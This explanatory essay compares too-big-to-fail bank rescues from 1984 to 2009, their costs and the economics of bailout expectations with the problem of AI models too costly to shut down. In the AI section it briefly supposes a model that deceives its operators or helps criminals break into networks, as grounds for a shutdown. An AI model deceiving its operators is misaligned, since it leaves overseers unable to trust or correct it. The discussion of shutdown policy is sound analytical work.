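# Too-big-to-fail banking as a precedent for AI systems too costly to shut down

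## What "too big to fail" means, for banks and for AI

"Too big to fail" describes a firm whose collapse would do so much harm to others that people expect the government to prevent it. The phrase is used mainly about banks. Governments have rescued large banks repeatedly, most famously in 1984 and 2008, and after 2008 they wrote laws meant to let such banks fail without harming everyone else. By 2026 a US senator and a US central banker had both applied the phrase to artificial intelligence. There it can mean that taxpayers might end up paying for a bankrupt AI company, or that a government might leave a dangerous AI system running because too much of the economy depends on it. Banking has a long record on the first problem but bears much less directly on the second.

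The phrase "too big to fail" was used about other companies before it was used about banks. A 1975 Business Week headline about the aircraft maker Lockheed read "When Companies Get Too Big to Fail" (Farber 2012, *Historical Echoes*). Journalists began applying the phrase to banks in the summer of 1984, when the US government rescued Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that was the country's seventh largest. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, the regulator C. T. Conover admitted at congressional hearings that autumn that the government had no way to manage the failure of the nation's largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." McKinney popularized the phrase and is often wrongly credited with coining it.

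The practice also predates 1984. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The 1970s Origins of Too Big to Fail*, US regulators bailed out a Detroit bank, the Bank of the Commonwealth, in 1972, partly because they thought it too big to fail. Its assets were about 0.1 percent of US GDP, so "big" is a loose word here. The FDIC (the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US agency that insures deposits and deals with failed banks) later called the phrase a "rather inaccurate sobriquet". After the 2008 crisis, the head of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave the official inquiry a fuller definition. A firm is too big to fail if its size, complexity, connections to other firms and critical functions, taken together, mean that its sudden liquidation would badly hurt the rest of the economy (Bernanke 2010). A critical function is a service whose sudden loss would seriously harm people or firms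 outside the provider.

### How a bank fails

A bank borrows from people who may want their money back at any moment, and lends to people who will repay over years. Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, explain the business with a balance sheet, which lists what the bank owns on one side and where the money came from on the other. The two sides always add up to the same total. Here is an invented bank with £100 of assets:

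| What the bank owns | £ | Where the money came from | £ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | Deposits and other borrowing | 92 |
| Loans | 90 | Capital | 8 |

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. It is a source of funding, and Farag and colleagues warn against picturing it as a reserve in a vault. Because the bank has no obligation to repay it, capital absorbs losses first. Suppose a bank owns £100 of assets and owes £92. If borrowers default on £5 of loans, the bank owns £95, still owes £92, and has £3 of capital left. The shareholders bear the loss and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers default on £12 instead, the bank owns £88 and owes £92. It is then insolvent, because even an unhurried sale of everything it owns would not fully repay its creditors.

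Now suppose every loan is good, but depositors ask for £15 on a single morning. The bank has £10 in cash. The rest of its money is in mortgages and business loans that borrowers don't have to repay for years. The bank owns more than it owes, but it is illiquid, meaning it doesn't have enough cash to pay what is due now.

Either condition can lead to the other. Suppose depositors ask for £50. The bank hands over its £10 in cash and must raise another £40 by selling loans in a hurry. If buyers will pay only 80p for each £1 of loans, the bank must sell £50 of loans to get it. The £10 loss is more than the bank's capital, so the shortage of cash has made it insolvent.

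A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw at once. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, uses a numerical example to show why a sensible depositor might join one. A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank, which invests the money in projects that return $2 per dollar if held to the end, but only $1 if cashed in halfway. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws halfway and $1.813 to anyone who waits. If 25 people need their money early, they withdraw $32 in total. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, enough to give the other 75 people the promised $1.813 each.

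Each depositor who leaves early takes out $1.28, but the bank has only $1 per depositor. If more than 56 people leave early, those who wait will get less than $1.28, so a patient depositor who expects that many to leave should leave too. If 79 try to leave, the bank owes them $101.12 and has only $100. Depositors bring about whichever outcome they all expect, calm or a run. Even a false newspaper story could start a run, since readers who know it is false may still expect others to act on it.

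The evidence since 1963 mostly suggests that runs rarely cause healthy banks to fail, although Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in their history of American money that year that many failed this way in the Great Depression. *Bank Failures* (2026), by the economists Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, draws on 160 years of US data covering more than 5,000 failures. Failing banks typically had falling income and mounting losses for years beforehand, with or without a run at the end. Before federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, creditors of failed banks got back 75 cents on the dollar on average, and federal examiners blamed runs or cash shortages in fewer than 20 of over 2,000 cases.

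One weakness of the recovery figure is that winding up a bank might itself destroy value. The same economists reply, in the Richmond Fed's *Bank Failures*, that the officials in charge sold assets over several years and avoided fire sales, though the Depression may be a partial exception. Overall, a run still looks more like the final stage of a troubled bank's failure than the cause of its trouble.

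This matters because the remedies differ. A central bank can fix a shortage of cash by lending. Bernanke (2010), in *Implications of the Financial Crisis for Economics*, credits the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot with the rule that in a panic, central banks should lend freely to solvent institutions against good collateral. Lending can't fix insolvency, because the money is already gone and somebody has to bear the loss.

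### Rescue and the expectation of rescue

In a bailout, the government puts public money or credit at risk to keep a failing firm from collapsing. Bernanke's testimony lists the usual methods as arranging a merger, lending, and injecting capital, all of which spare at least some creditors a loss. Regulators have generally preferred to find a buyer, and the bailouts came when no suitable one was available in time. The Cleveland Fed calculates that healthier banks took over about 72 percent of the US commercial banks that failed between 1970 and 1984, often with FDIC help.

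The harm that a private firm's failure would do to others is the justification for spending public money on it. Systemic importance is the degree to which one firm's failure would damage the wider financial system or economy. After the crisis, the G20 governments asked for guidance on how to judge it. The IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) offered three main criteria: size, connections to other firms, and substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully customers could get the same service from someone else. (The BIS is a bank for central banks; the FSB coordinates financial regulators.) Firms that settle payments between banks, for example, may have no immediate substitute. The guidance treats systemic importance as a matter of judgment and degree that also depends on conditions, since a failure may start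 a panic in a bad year even if it would have had little effect in a good one.

After a few government rescues, people begin to expect more. An implicit guarantee is a widely held expectation of government rescue that no law or contract promises. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US mortgage companies, were nominally private, but investors assumed the government would cover their debts if necessary, which let the companies borrow more cheaply than their competitors.

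Cheap borrowing leads to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. In a bank, it works mostly through the lenders. Lenders who might lose money charge a risky bank more and monitor it. If they expect a rescue, they have little reason to do either, so the bank can take bigger risks without paying more to borrow. Bernanke argued that in some sense this did the real damage, well before the crisis itself.

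### AI providers

An AI provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs general-purpose AI models that other firms and governments build into their work. Physically, a model is a very large file of numbers and the computers needed to run it. Most customers never hold the file. Their software sends requests over the internet to a data center through an API (application programming interface) and receives answers. A hospital's note-taking tool and an insurer's claims software may both use the same model.

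Conventional software installed on a customer's own machines often keeps working for years after its maker goes out of business, but a model behind an API stops working for every customer as soon as the provider stops running it. Some customers may not know they depend on the model, because they bought a product from a software firm that rents it from the provider.

Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the model file, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the copies keep working whatever happens to the developer. This makes a developer's bankruptcy much less disruptive, but it also means that nobody can reliably switch the model off.

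An AI provider's customers have much less reason to run than a bank's depositors. They stand to lose the service, but apart from prepaid credit they have no money with the provider, and leaving early does not get them a bigger share of anything. A provider can still face something like a run, but it would come from its lenders and investors.

### Bankruptcy, outage and shutdown

Most public talk of AI being too big to fail is about money. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'*, reports that Jeff Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, raised the question because of the scale of AI investment. Senator Adam Schiff raised the same worry in November 2026 in *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026). He describes a buildout that rests on opaque debt, suspects that investors are counting on a rescue like the one in 2008, and wants Congress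 to rule one out in advance.

A crash in AI investments could hurt many people without interrupting any service. In finance, the IMF, BIS and FSB recognise that a collapse in asset prices can do serious economic harm, but they count it as a systemic event only if it disrupts a financial service. For AI, the corresponding question is what would make a model that people rely on stop working. This could happen in three quite different ways, which people conflate when they use "too big to fail" loosely.

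In a bankruptcy, the provider cannot pay its debts, but nothing is wrong with its model. Customers and the government both want the service to continue. The open questions are who pays and whether a buyer or a public authority can keep the computers running in the meantime. Regulators have faced this problem with banks many times, so bank rescues are a direct precedent.

**Outage.** The service stops by accident, perhaps because of a fire in a data center or a faulty update. The provider is solvent, the model is sound, and everybody wants the service restored. Engineers have to fix the problem, and the history of bailouts offers them little help. Outages are still useful evidence because they show who depended on the model and how heavily.

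In a **shutdown** case, the authorities want to withdraw a model because they judge it dangerous, even if its provider is profitable. They might have found, for example, that it deceives its operators or helps criminals break into computer networks.

The tools of a bank rescue don't help when an AI system has to be shut down, because the service itself is the hazard. A merger would give the same dangerous model a new owner, and a loan or an injection of capital would pay to keep it running. The government has to end the service rather than try to preserve it, and move users to a fallback such as an older system, a rival model or a human process that can take over the work.

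Bank rescues are therefore only an indirect precedent for a shutdown, but they are still somewhat useful. The Cleveland Fed defines the too-big-to-fail problem as regulators' unwillingness to close a large troubled bank because they believe the short-term costs are too high. The definition still makes sense with "model" in place of "bank". The closest banking parallel is probably forbearance, in which a supervisor lets a failing or rule-breaking firm carry on in the hope that it recovers. Correia, Luck and Verner observe in the Richmond Fed article that modern bank failures are typically supervisory decisions, and that regulators can choose when to close a troubled bank. An official deciding whether to withdraw a dangerous model would similarly have to weigh the immediate, visible harm of withdrawing it against a harm that might never come.

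The parallel is still loose. When a supervisor waits too long to act on an insolvent bank, the result is mostly a larger financial loss, which someone can eventually cover. Waiting too long to shut down a dangerous AI model could allow harm, some of which might be irreparable.

An order to withdraw an AI provider's main model would cut off much of its revenue and might bankrupt it, which gives a government one more reason to hesitate. But whether a government would rescue a bankrupt provider is a separate question from whether it would switch off a dangerous model. Congress could make and keep the pledge Schiff wants without settling whether a regulator would withdraw a profitable company's most widely used model.

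## How regulators came to rescue failing banks, 1984 to 2009

Between 1984 and 2009, US officials repeatedly decided that they could not let a large financial firm simply close. The exception was Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008 without a buyer or a public rescue. Officials usually had only days to decide and incomplete information, and they often relied on legal powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

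### Continental Illinois

In the late 1970s Continental set out to become one of the country's largest business lenders. Its commercial and industrial loans grew from about $5 billion in 1976 to more than $14 billion in 1981, according to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 1980s banking crises. It also bought about $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that lent to speculative oil and gas ventures. Penn Square failed in July 1982, and many of its loans were nearly worthless.

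Illinois law barred banks from opening branches, so Continental Illinois had few household depositors. It relied on large, short-term deposits from other banks, companies and foreign investors. Federal Reserve History puts insured deposits at about 15 percent of the bank's liabilities, so most of its funders had reason to withdraw their money if they doubted its solvency.

Regulators had a chance to act earlier. After Penn Square failed, Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), privately urged Continental's directors to change the bank's management and lending policy. The directors refused. William Isaac, then chairman of the FDIC, later recalled that they told Volcker and Conover this would be the end of the bank and the regulators would be to blame. The regulators did not force the changes. The Fed's general counsel thought the damage was already done by then, and the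 FDIC considers this likely.

The run came in May 1984, after rumors that Continental was close to bankruptcy. On May 10 Conover's office announced that it knew of no significant change in the bank's operations that would justify the rumors. Seven days later he wrote to the FDIC that the bank might become unable to pay its debts. Continental's borrowing from the Fed had risen from $850 million to $4.7 billion in a week, according to the House Banking Committee staff report *Continental Illinois National Bank* (1985). Sixteen large banks arranged a $4.5 billion credit line, but the withdrawals continued.

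Isaac (1984), in *Federal Assistance to Continental Illinois Corporation and Continental Illinois National Bank*, told Congress that the FDIC had four options in theory: close the bank and pay the insured depositors, arrange a hasty merger, give permanent aid at once, or give temporary aid while it looked for something better. The FDIC rejected closure because it feared contagion, the spread of one firm's failure to others.

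One way Continental's failure could have spread was through direct losses to other banks. Almost 2,300 small banks had nearly $6 billion in Continental. Sixty-six of them had more than their entire capital there, and another 113 had at least half. Liquidation would also have tied up more than $30 billion of claims for years, even for creditors who eventually recovered their money.

These figures became the standard justification for the rescue, but they overstate the danger because the FDIC's staff made no allowance for deposit insurance or for what a liquidation would recover. The bank-by-bank figures also came late, in a memo dated June 19, a month after the FDIC had promised to protect every depositor. Conover told Congress that a hundred more banks could easily have failed, but Isaac denied ever making such a forecast. When the committee's chairman pressed him, Isaac said that the numbers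 available in May were "very rough" and that the whole business was one of "educated guesses".

Officials also feared runs on other large banks that investors already distrusted. A week after the first package of aid, rumors about Manufacturers Hanover, a New York bank, drove its share price down 11 percent in a day. According to Federal Reserve History, researchers who later studied bank share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence that investors expected contagion.

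The remaining worry was that customers would lose services they relied on. Continental cleared checks for hundreds of smaller banks, ran payrolls for companies and handled clearing accounts for major commodity exchanges. (Clearing payments or trades means working out and settling what each party owes.) FDIC staff argued that so many customers would struggle to find replacements quickly. This harm depends on how easily the services can be replaced, so it could occur even if every creditor were eventually repaid.

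To rescue Continental, the FDIC relied on a clause from 1950. The agency normally could not spend more on saving a bank than it would cost to liquidate it, but the clause lifted that limit if the bank was "essential to provide adequate banking services in its community". The FDIC had used the clause only five times before. Its lawyers argued that Continental's community included the national banking system, but the House Banking Committee staff doubted that Congress had ever intended that reading.

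On May 17 the FDIC and a group of banks put in $2 billion, the Fed promised to meet the bank's cash needs, and the FDIC guaranteed all depositors and general creditors, however large their claims. Regulators then spent two months looking for a buyer without finding one. In July the FDIC bought bad loans with a book value of $4.5 billion for $3.5 billion, and added $1 billion of capital in return for the right to 80 percent of the parent company. The top managers lost their jobs, and the shareholders eventually lost their investment. The FDIC's final loss was about $1.1 billion.

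Conover's testimony that September made a single rescue look like a policy. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by R Street, reported that the government "won't currently allow any of the nation's 11 largest banks to fail". Conover had admitted only that regulators did not yet have a way to manage such a failure. The FDIC therefore thinks "too big to liquidate" would have been a better phrase. The difference hardly matters to large depositors because, as the House Banking Committee staff pointed out, a slow failure gives uninsured depositors time to withdraw their money without loss.

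Congress tightened the rules in 1991 by requiring the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, even if uninsured depositors lost money. An exception for systemic risk required a two-thirds vote of both the FDIC and Fed boards, and then the approval of the Treasury secretary in consultation with the president. These rules applied to banks that took insured deposits, but the trouble in 2008 began at firms that did not.

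### Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Bear Stearns, an investment bank with nearly $400 billion of assets, had no insured deposits and relied heavily on repos, in which a firm borrows cash, often overnight, and hands over securities worth somewhat more than the loan. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to investigate the crisis, describes a run on Bear within a single week in March 2008 by its repo lenders, its hedge fund customers and the firms on the other side of its derivatives contracts. Bankers had wrongly thought of repos as stable funding because lenders seemed well protected by their ability to sell the securities if the borrower defaulted.

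Repo runs spread losses through forced sales. A firm that cannot renew its repos has to sell securities quickly, which pushes down their price. Other firms that own similar securities must then report losses. Their lenders ask for more collateral, so these firms sell too. The falling prices can hurt even firms that never lent to the one that failed.

On Thursday, March 13, Bear told the Fed that it would not have enough cash for the next day. The 1991 exception did not apply, because Bear was not an insured bank. The Fed turned to Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which let it lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank". On Friday it lent $12.9 billion against assets worth $13.8 billion, and the loan was repaid on Monday with nearly $4 million in interest. According to the Federal Reserve's *Bear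 Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*, officials were worried about similar firms and about the markets in which Bear was a large trader, including the repo market and securities clearing.

The Friday loan gave Bear Stearns the weekend to find a buyer. JPMorgan Chase was the only viable bidder, and it did not want all of Bear's mortgage assets. The New York Fed therefore set up a company, Maiden Lane, to buy about $30 billion of them. JPMorgan lent the company roughly $1 billion and would take the first losses up to that amount. The New York Fed lent the other $29 billion and would absorb any further losses, so the public took on most of the risk in the assets JPMorgan had refused.

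The government next rescued Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which together owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages. Banks and foreign central banks held large amounts of their debt, and a default would have caused these holders direct losses. It would also have interrupted a service, since most new US mortgages by then depended on the two companies to buy or guarantee them. In July 2008 Congress gave the Treasury power to support the companies. On September 7 their regulator took control of both, and the Treasury promised each up to $100 billion, a limit it later raised. Bondholders lost nothing, though shareholders lost almost everything.

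### Lehman Brothers

After Bear's collapse, most observers expected Lehman to be next. Officials had six months to prepare but learned little, according to *September 2008*, the chapter on Lehman in the FCIC's report. They knew that the firm held real estate of doubtful value and depended on short-term loans, but not who its derivatives counterparties were or how much each party would owe if Lehman failed.

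New York Fed officials were also "very reluctant" to request copies of the contracts, because they feared that word of the request would send a "huge negative signal". One official thought that even forming an industry group to plan for a default might "spook the market". A letter asking Lehman for the information was still a draft in September.

Lehman's lenders pulled their funding in the week of September 8. That weekend Barclays nearly bought the firm, but British regulators would not approve the deal without a shareholder vote, which would have taken a month or two. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15.

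Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman at the time, has said many times that the Fed wanted to save Lehman but legally could not. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act required satisfactory security for a loan, and by Bernanke's account Lehman's collateral fell well short of what it needed to borrow. He also told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that lending to Lehman during the run would not have saved it and would have left taxpayers with tens of billions of dollars in losses.

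The economist Laurence Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, went through the documents and the balance sheet and concluded that this explanation is wrong. Ball's simplest calculation imagines the worst possible run. Lehman had assets of about $570 billion, on a realistic valuation, and liabilities of about the same amount. But $115 billion of the liabilities were unsecured bonds that did not fall due for at least a year, and whose holders could not run. If every other creditor had demanded cash at once and Lehman had been unable to sell anything, it would have had to borrow

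$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion.

Once Lehman Brothers had repaid its secured lenders, all $570 billion of its assets would have been free to serve as collateral. The Fed would therefore have held $115 billion more in collateral than it had lent.

Officials' statements tended to blur the difference between being insolvent and lacking good collateral. Lehman may well have been insolvent. Other financial firms thought it had overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put its capital between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. But a firm with no capital left can still have good collateral, because its long-term bondholders absorb losses after its shareholders do. On Ball's figures, Lehman's assets would have had to lose a further 20 percent of their value before the Fed lost anything.

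A real rescue would probably have needed much less. Ball estimates that $88 billion would have kept Lehman going for weeks or months, and that Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets acceptable as collateral at a lending facility the Fed already ran for investment banks. The Fed restricted Lehman's access to this facility. It refused to lend to Lehman's London subsidiary, but a week later it lent to the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

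What officials said at the time is even harder to reconcile with the legal explanation. Ball found almost no discussion of Lehman's collateral before the bankruptcy, and none of Section 13(3) as an obstacle. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare. The argument about collateral first appeared on October 7. Bernanke later said he regretted his testimony to Congress and called it misleading. When the FCIC asked him in writing for the dollar amount of the collateral shortfall, he did not give a figure.

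Ball's alternative explanation is partly political. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, had no legal authority over the Fed's lending but took charge of the talks. Critics had attacked him over Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and he reportedly ruled out help for Lehman, saying "I can't be Mr. Bailout". His chief of staff had written a few days earlier that a bailout would be "horrible in the press". Phil Angelides, who chaired the FCIC, also thought officials had made "a conscious policy decision not to rescue the entity", according to HousingWire's *Crisis panel chair*.

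Ball is more convincing about why the Fed did not lend than about what would have happened if it had. The worst-case calculation treats Lehman's assets as a single pool, though they were spread across many subsidiaries, and some bankers at the New York Fed that weekend thought the real estate might be worth half its stated value or less. Ball accepts that Lehman might have failed later even with a loan. But the standard "secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank" leaves room for judgment, and the Fed was about to apply it much more loosely to another firm.

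### After Lehman

That firm was AIG, a giant insurer that had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage-related securities. As the securities fell in value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, its contracts obliged it to hand over cash it did not have. Banks in the United States and Europe were relying on AIG's promises, so they would have borne losses if it defaulted. On September 16, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for a stake of almost 80 percent. The collateral included shares in AIG's own insurance subsidiaries, which had no market price. Ball argues that the shares might have been worth less than the loan, and that the Fed took more risk than it would have by lending to Lehman.

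Lehman's failure had meanwhile spread through the channels officials had feared in 1984, but faster. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that savers treated like a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt and could no longer pay its investors a full dollar per share. Investors then pulled money out of other such funds, including some that had never owned Lehman debt. The funds in turn stopped buying commercial paper, the short-term IOUs that large companies use to cover wages and bills. According to the FCIC, creditors suspected that many other large firms were close to failure, and Lehman's failure seemed to prove that the government would not save them all.

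Officials responded by protecting whole classes of creditors. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds, the Fed began to buy commercial paper, and the FDIC used the 1991 exception to guarantee new bank debt and the large accounts companies use to make payments.

Paulson also asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets. The House voted the plan down on September 29, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version four days later as the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Treasury soon decided that buying assets would take too long and bought shares in banks instead. It started with nine of the largest banks and included some that did not want the money, so that accepting it would not mark a bank as weak.

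Most of the people involved concluded that they could not risk another sudden bankruptcy of a large financial firm during a panic. They also complained that they had been forced to choose between bankruptcy and bailout, and this complaint led to the reforms of 2010.

Lehman's bankruptcy is strong evidence against closing a large firm overnight without a plan, but much weaker evidence against a closure that the authorities have prepared for and are willing to finance. AIG and many banks had made disastrous mortgage investments of their own, and some would have been in trouble whatever happened to Lehman. The bankruptcy was also about as disorderly as it could have been. Lehman's executives began to plan a six-month wind-down on the Sunday and dropped it when they realized the Fed would not lend them the cash. The New York brokerage, the only part that did get Fed loans, stayed open for three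 more days, long enough for Barclays to buy much of it.

### What the rescues cost

Many people assume that the rescues of 2008 cost taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars. In cash terms, most of them made money.

| Rescue | Public money | Result in cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continental Illinois | $1 billion of capital, $3.5 billion for bad loans | Loss of about $1.1 billion |
| Bear Stearns | $29 billion loan to Maiden Lane | Full repayment with interest |
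| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | About $191 billion | $301 billion in dividends by 2019 |
| AIG | Up to $182 billion committed | Gain of about $23 billion |
| TARP investments in banks | $245 billion | Gain of about $30 billion |

TARP as a whole cost about $31 billion, mainly because it also paid for mortgage relief, which nobody expected to be repaid, and for the rescue of two carmakers. The FDIC gets its money from fees on banks, so Continental's loss did not fall directly on taxpayers. Isaac told Congress that "not one nickel" of tax money was involved. The House Banking Committee staff replied that banks' customers and shareholders ultimately bear such costs.

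A gain in cash does not show that a loan was a good deal when the government made it. Suppose the government lends $100 for a year at 4 percent to a firm that has a one-in-five chance of collapse, in which case it will recover only $50. On average the government can expect

0.8 × $104 + 0.2 × $50 = $93.20.

So it has given away about $7 at the outset, even though the accounts will show a $4 profit four times out of five. Likewise, according to Federal Reserve History, the $1.1 billion figure for Continental probably understates the true cost, because it leaves out what an investor would have demanded for taking the same risk. The point applies even more strongly to 2008. Ball notes that the Fed might have lost heavily on Bear Stearns's assets if markets had not recovered so strongly in 2009. That recovery was partly a result of the government's other rescues, so the profits on the individual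 loans were not independent.

The rescues were meant to prevent harm to other people, so even a loss would not show that a rescue was a mistake. It has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. The Congressional Budget Office tried to make this comparison for Continental in October 1984. It estimated that the direct effect on the budget would be between a gain of $0.2 billion and a loss of $3.8 billion, but said that the long-term cost of letting the bank fail was impossible to measure and "could have been enormous". The accounts also leave out any moral hazard that the rescues created by repaying nearly all the creditors who had financed the risk-taking.

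## Why promises of no bailout are not believed

A government that wants banks to be careful has good reason to announce that it will never rescue one. But when a large bank is about to fail, the same government usually has good reason to rescue it. Lenders can predict this, so they ignore the announcement and keep lending to large banks at low interest rates. Officials may mean the promise when they make it and still break it later.

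### Time inconsistency

Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing a certain bank would do £50 billion of damage to everyone else, and that rescuing it would cost taxpayers £20 billion. On the day the bank fails, a rescue is the better choice. But the expectation of a rescue also affects how often the bank fails. Say that it has a 10 percent chance of failing in any year if its lenders expect a rescue, but only a 2 percent chance if they are certain there will be none, because then they watch it more closely. The average cost per year is

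10% × £20 billion = £2 billion if lenders expect a rescue, and

2% × £50 billion = £1 billion if they are certain there will be none.

The government wants lenders to believe that it will never rescue the bank, but if the bank is about to fail, the government will still want to rescue it. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that an authority gains by promising one thing now and doing another later. The general theory dates from the 1970s, but Bagehot had already recognized the problem with bank rescues in 1873. In *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, Mailath and Mester (1994) applied the theory to regulators and asked which closure policies are credible, meaning that a regulator would actually carry them out.

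Gary Stern, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis from 1985 to 2009, wrote in *Thoughts on Designing Credible Policies After Financial Modernization* (2000) that officials give in because they fear the anger of the people who would lose money and the failure of other banks. They know that a rescue encourages moral hazard, but the harm from that comes later, while the benefit is immediate. They may also tell themselves that this rescue is a one-off. Creditors don't believe that, because they can see that officials will face the same choice next time.

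Research showing that bank failures rarely spread does little to make promises of no bailout more believable. An official can't be sure that a particular bank's failure won't spread. If they refuse a rescue that turns out to have been needed, the damage could be enormous, so even a small chance of disaster can persuade them to rescue the bank.

In *Too Big To Fail*, Stern and Feldman (2003) quote an argument that the economist Thomas Mayer made in 1975, almost a decade before the rescue of Continental Illinois. Mayer admitted that in each case the costs of letting a large bank fail are immediate, while the benefits are indirect and come later. But a government that saves one large bank will probably save the next, then medium-sized banks, then small ones, and eventually other kinds of firm. Mayer thought that officials should count the cost of this whole sequence when they decide about the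 first bank, which they generally fail to do because of time inconsistency.

Some officials doubted that there was a problem. In March 2007 Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, said she was "hard-pressed to envision" officials giving significant protection to uninsured creditors. A year later the Fed helped rescue Bear Stearns, whose creditors were paid in full. By October 2009 Bair was saying that too big to fail had "become worse", because a guarantee that used to be implicit was now explicit. Stern and his colleague Ron Feldman had warned against rescues for years, but in a 2008 essay for the Minneapolis Fed they called the new support justified, while adding that it had made the problem larger.

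Time inconsistency means that officials will choose a rescue if they think closure would do more damage than the rescue would cost, so it doesn't guarantee a rescue for every large firm. Officials may also count the political harm to themselves, as Paulson seems to have done with Lehman. Lehman's creditors had some reason to expect help after the rescue of Bear Stearns, but they didn't get it. Within two days of Lehman's bankruptcy, officials had seen some of the damage and rescued AIG, so anyone who had bet on a general change of policy was wrong too.

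### How a guarantee rewards risk

An example shows how an expected rescue changes a bank's behaviour. A bank has £100 to invest, of which £10 is its shareholders' money and £90 is borrowed. Lenders need an expected return of 2 percent, so they must get back £91.80 on average. The bank can choose between two projects. The safe one pays £105 for certain. The risky one pays £130 or £60 with equal chance, so it pays £95 on average, a loss of £5.

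If lenders are sure that the government will repay them whatever happens, they charge 2 percent for either project. With the safe project, the shareholders keep

£105 − £91.80 = £13.20.

With the risky project, they keep £130 − £91.80 = £38.20 if it succeeds. If it fails they get nothing, but they don't have to make up the shortfall either. On average they get

½ × £38.20 + ½ × £0 = £19.10.

The shareholders therefore prefer the risky project.

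Now suppose there is no guarantee and lenders can see which project the bank has chosen. They still charge 2 percent for the safe one. If the risky project fails, they will recover only £60, so they need a larger repayment when it succeeds. The repayment R has to satisfy

½ × R + ½ × £60 = £91.80,

which gives R = £123.60, an interest rate of about 37 percent. The shareholders keep £6.40 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, or £3.20 on average. They choose the safe project.

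| Average result | Safe project | Risky project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project pays | £105 | £95 |
| Shareholders get, if the debt is guaranteed | £13.20 | £19.10 |
| Shareholders get, if lenders bear the loss | £13.20 | £3.20 |
| Government pays on its guarantee | £0 | £15.90 |

If the bank takes the risky project, the guarantee costs the government £15.90 on average, the difference between £19.10 and £3.20. The shareholders gain £5.90 of this by switching from the safe project, and the other £10 is wasted.

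The example assumes that lenders can see what the bank does. If they couldn't, the shareholders would be tempted to borrow at 2 percent and gamble even without a guarantee. This is why lenders with money at risk often write conditions into the loan.

More capital also reduces the temptation to gamble. If the shareholders had put in £22 and borrowed only £78, they would slightly prefer the safe project even with a full guarantee, because a failed gamble would cost them more of their own money. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) makes the related argument that a government unable to stop itself from rescuing firms can at least reduce its temptation to do so by limiting how much they may borrow.

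### Too many to fail

A government may also rescue banks that are individually unimportant if enough of them fail together. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) argue that if only a few banks fail, healthy ones can buy them. If many fail, there aren't enough healthy banks left to buy them all, and the regulator does better to rescue some or all of them.

A government can let one bank fail but will have to step in when several fail together, which gives banks a reason to make the same bets. Suppose two banks can each lend in the north or in the south. Each region has an independent 10 percent chance of a slump, and a slump ruins any bank that has lent there. If the banks choose different regions, they fail together only 1 percent of the time. If they choose the same region, they fail together 10 percent of the time. Each bank's own chance of failing is 10 percent either way,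 but a bank that copies its rival ensures that if it fails, the rival will too, and the government will have to step in.

Banks that herd give up the chance to survive a rival's failure and buy it cheaply, so herding pays only if the expected rescue is worth more than that chance. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that the incentive to herd is stronger for small banks. This makes sense, since a small bank, unlike a giant one, can't hope for a rescue if it fails alone.

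Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, banks choose how much to rely on short-term borrowing, which lets them grow but leaves them exposed if markets freeze. The authorities can help by cutting interest rates, but they can't limit the cut to the banks in trouble. The cut also helps firms with bad projects and damages the central bank's credibility. These drawbacks are much the same whether one bank needs help or a hundred do, so the authorities act only if much of the industry is in trouble.

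A bank that relies on short-term debt will get help if its rivals all do the same, but not if they are careful. When help is coming, a careful bank just earns less than the others. Farhi and Tirole illustrate the attitude with a remark by Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, who said shortly before the crisis that while the music played, "you have to get up and dance".

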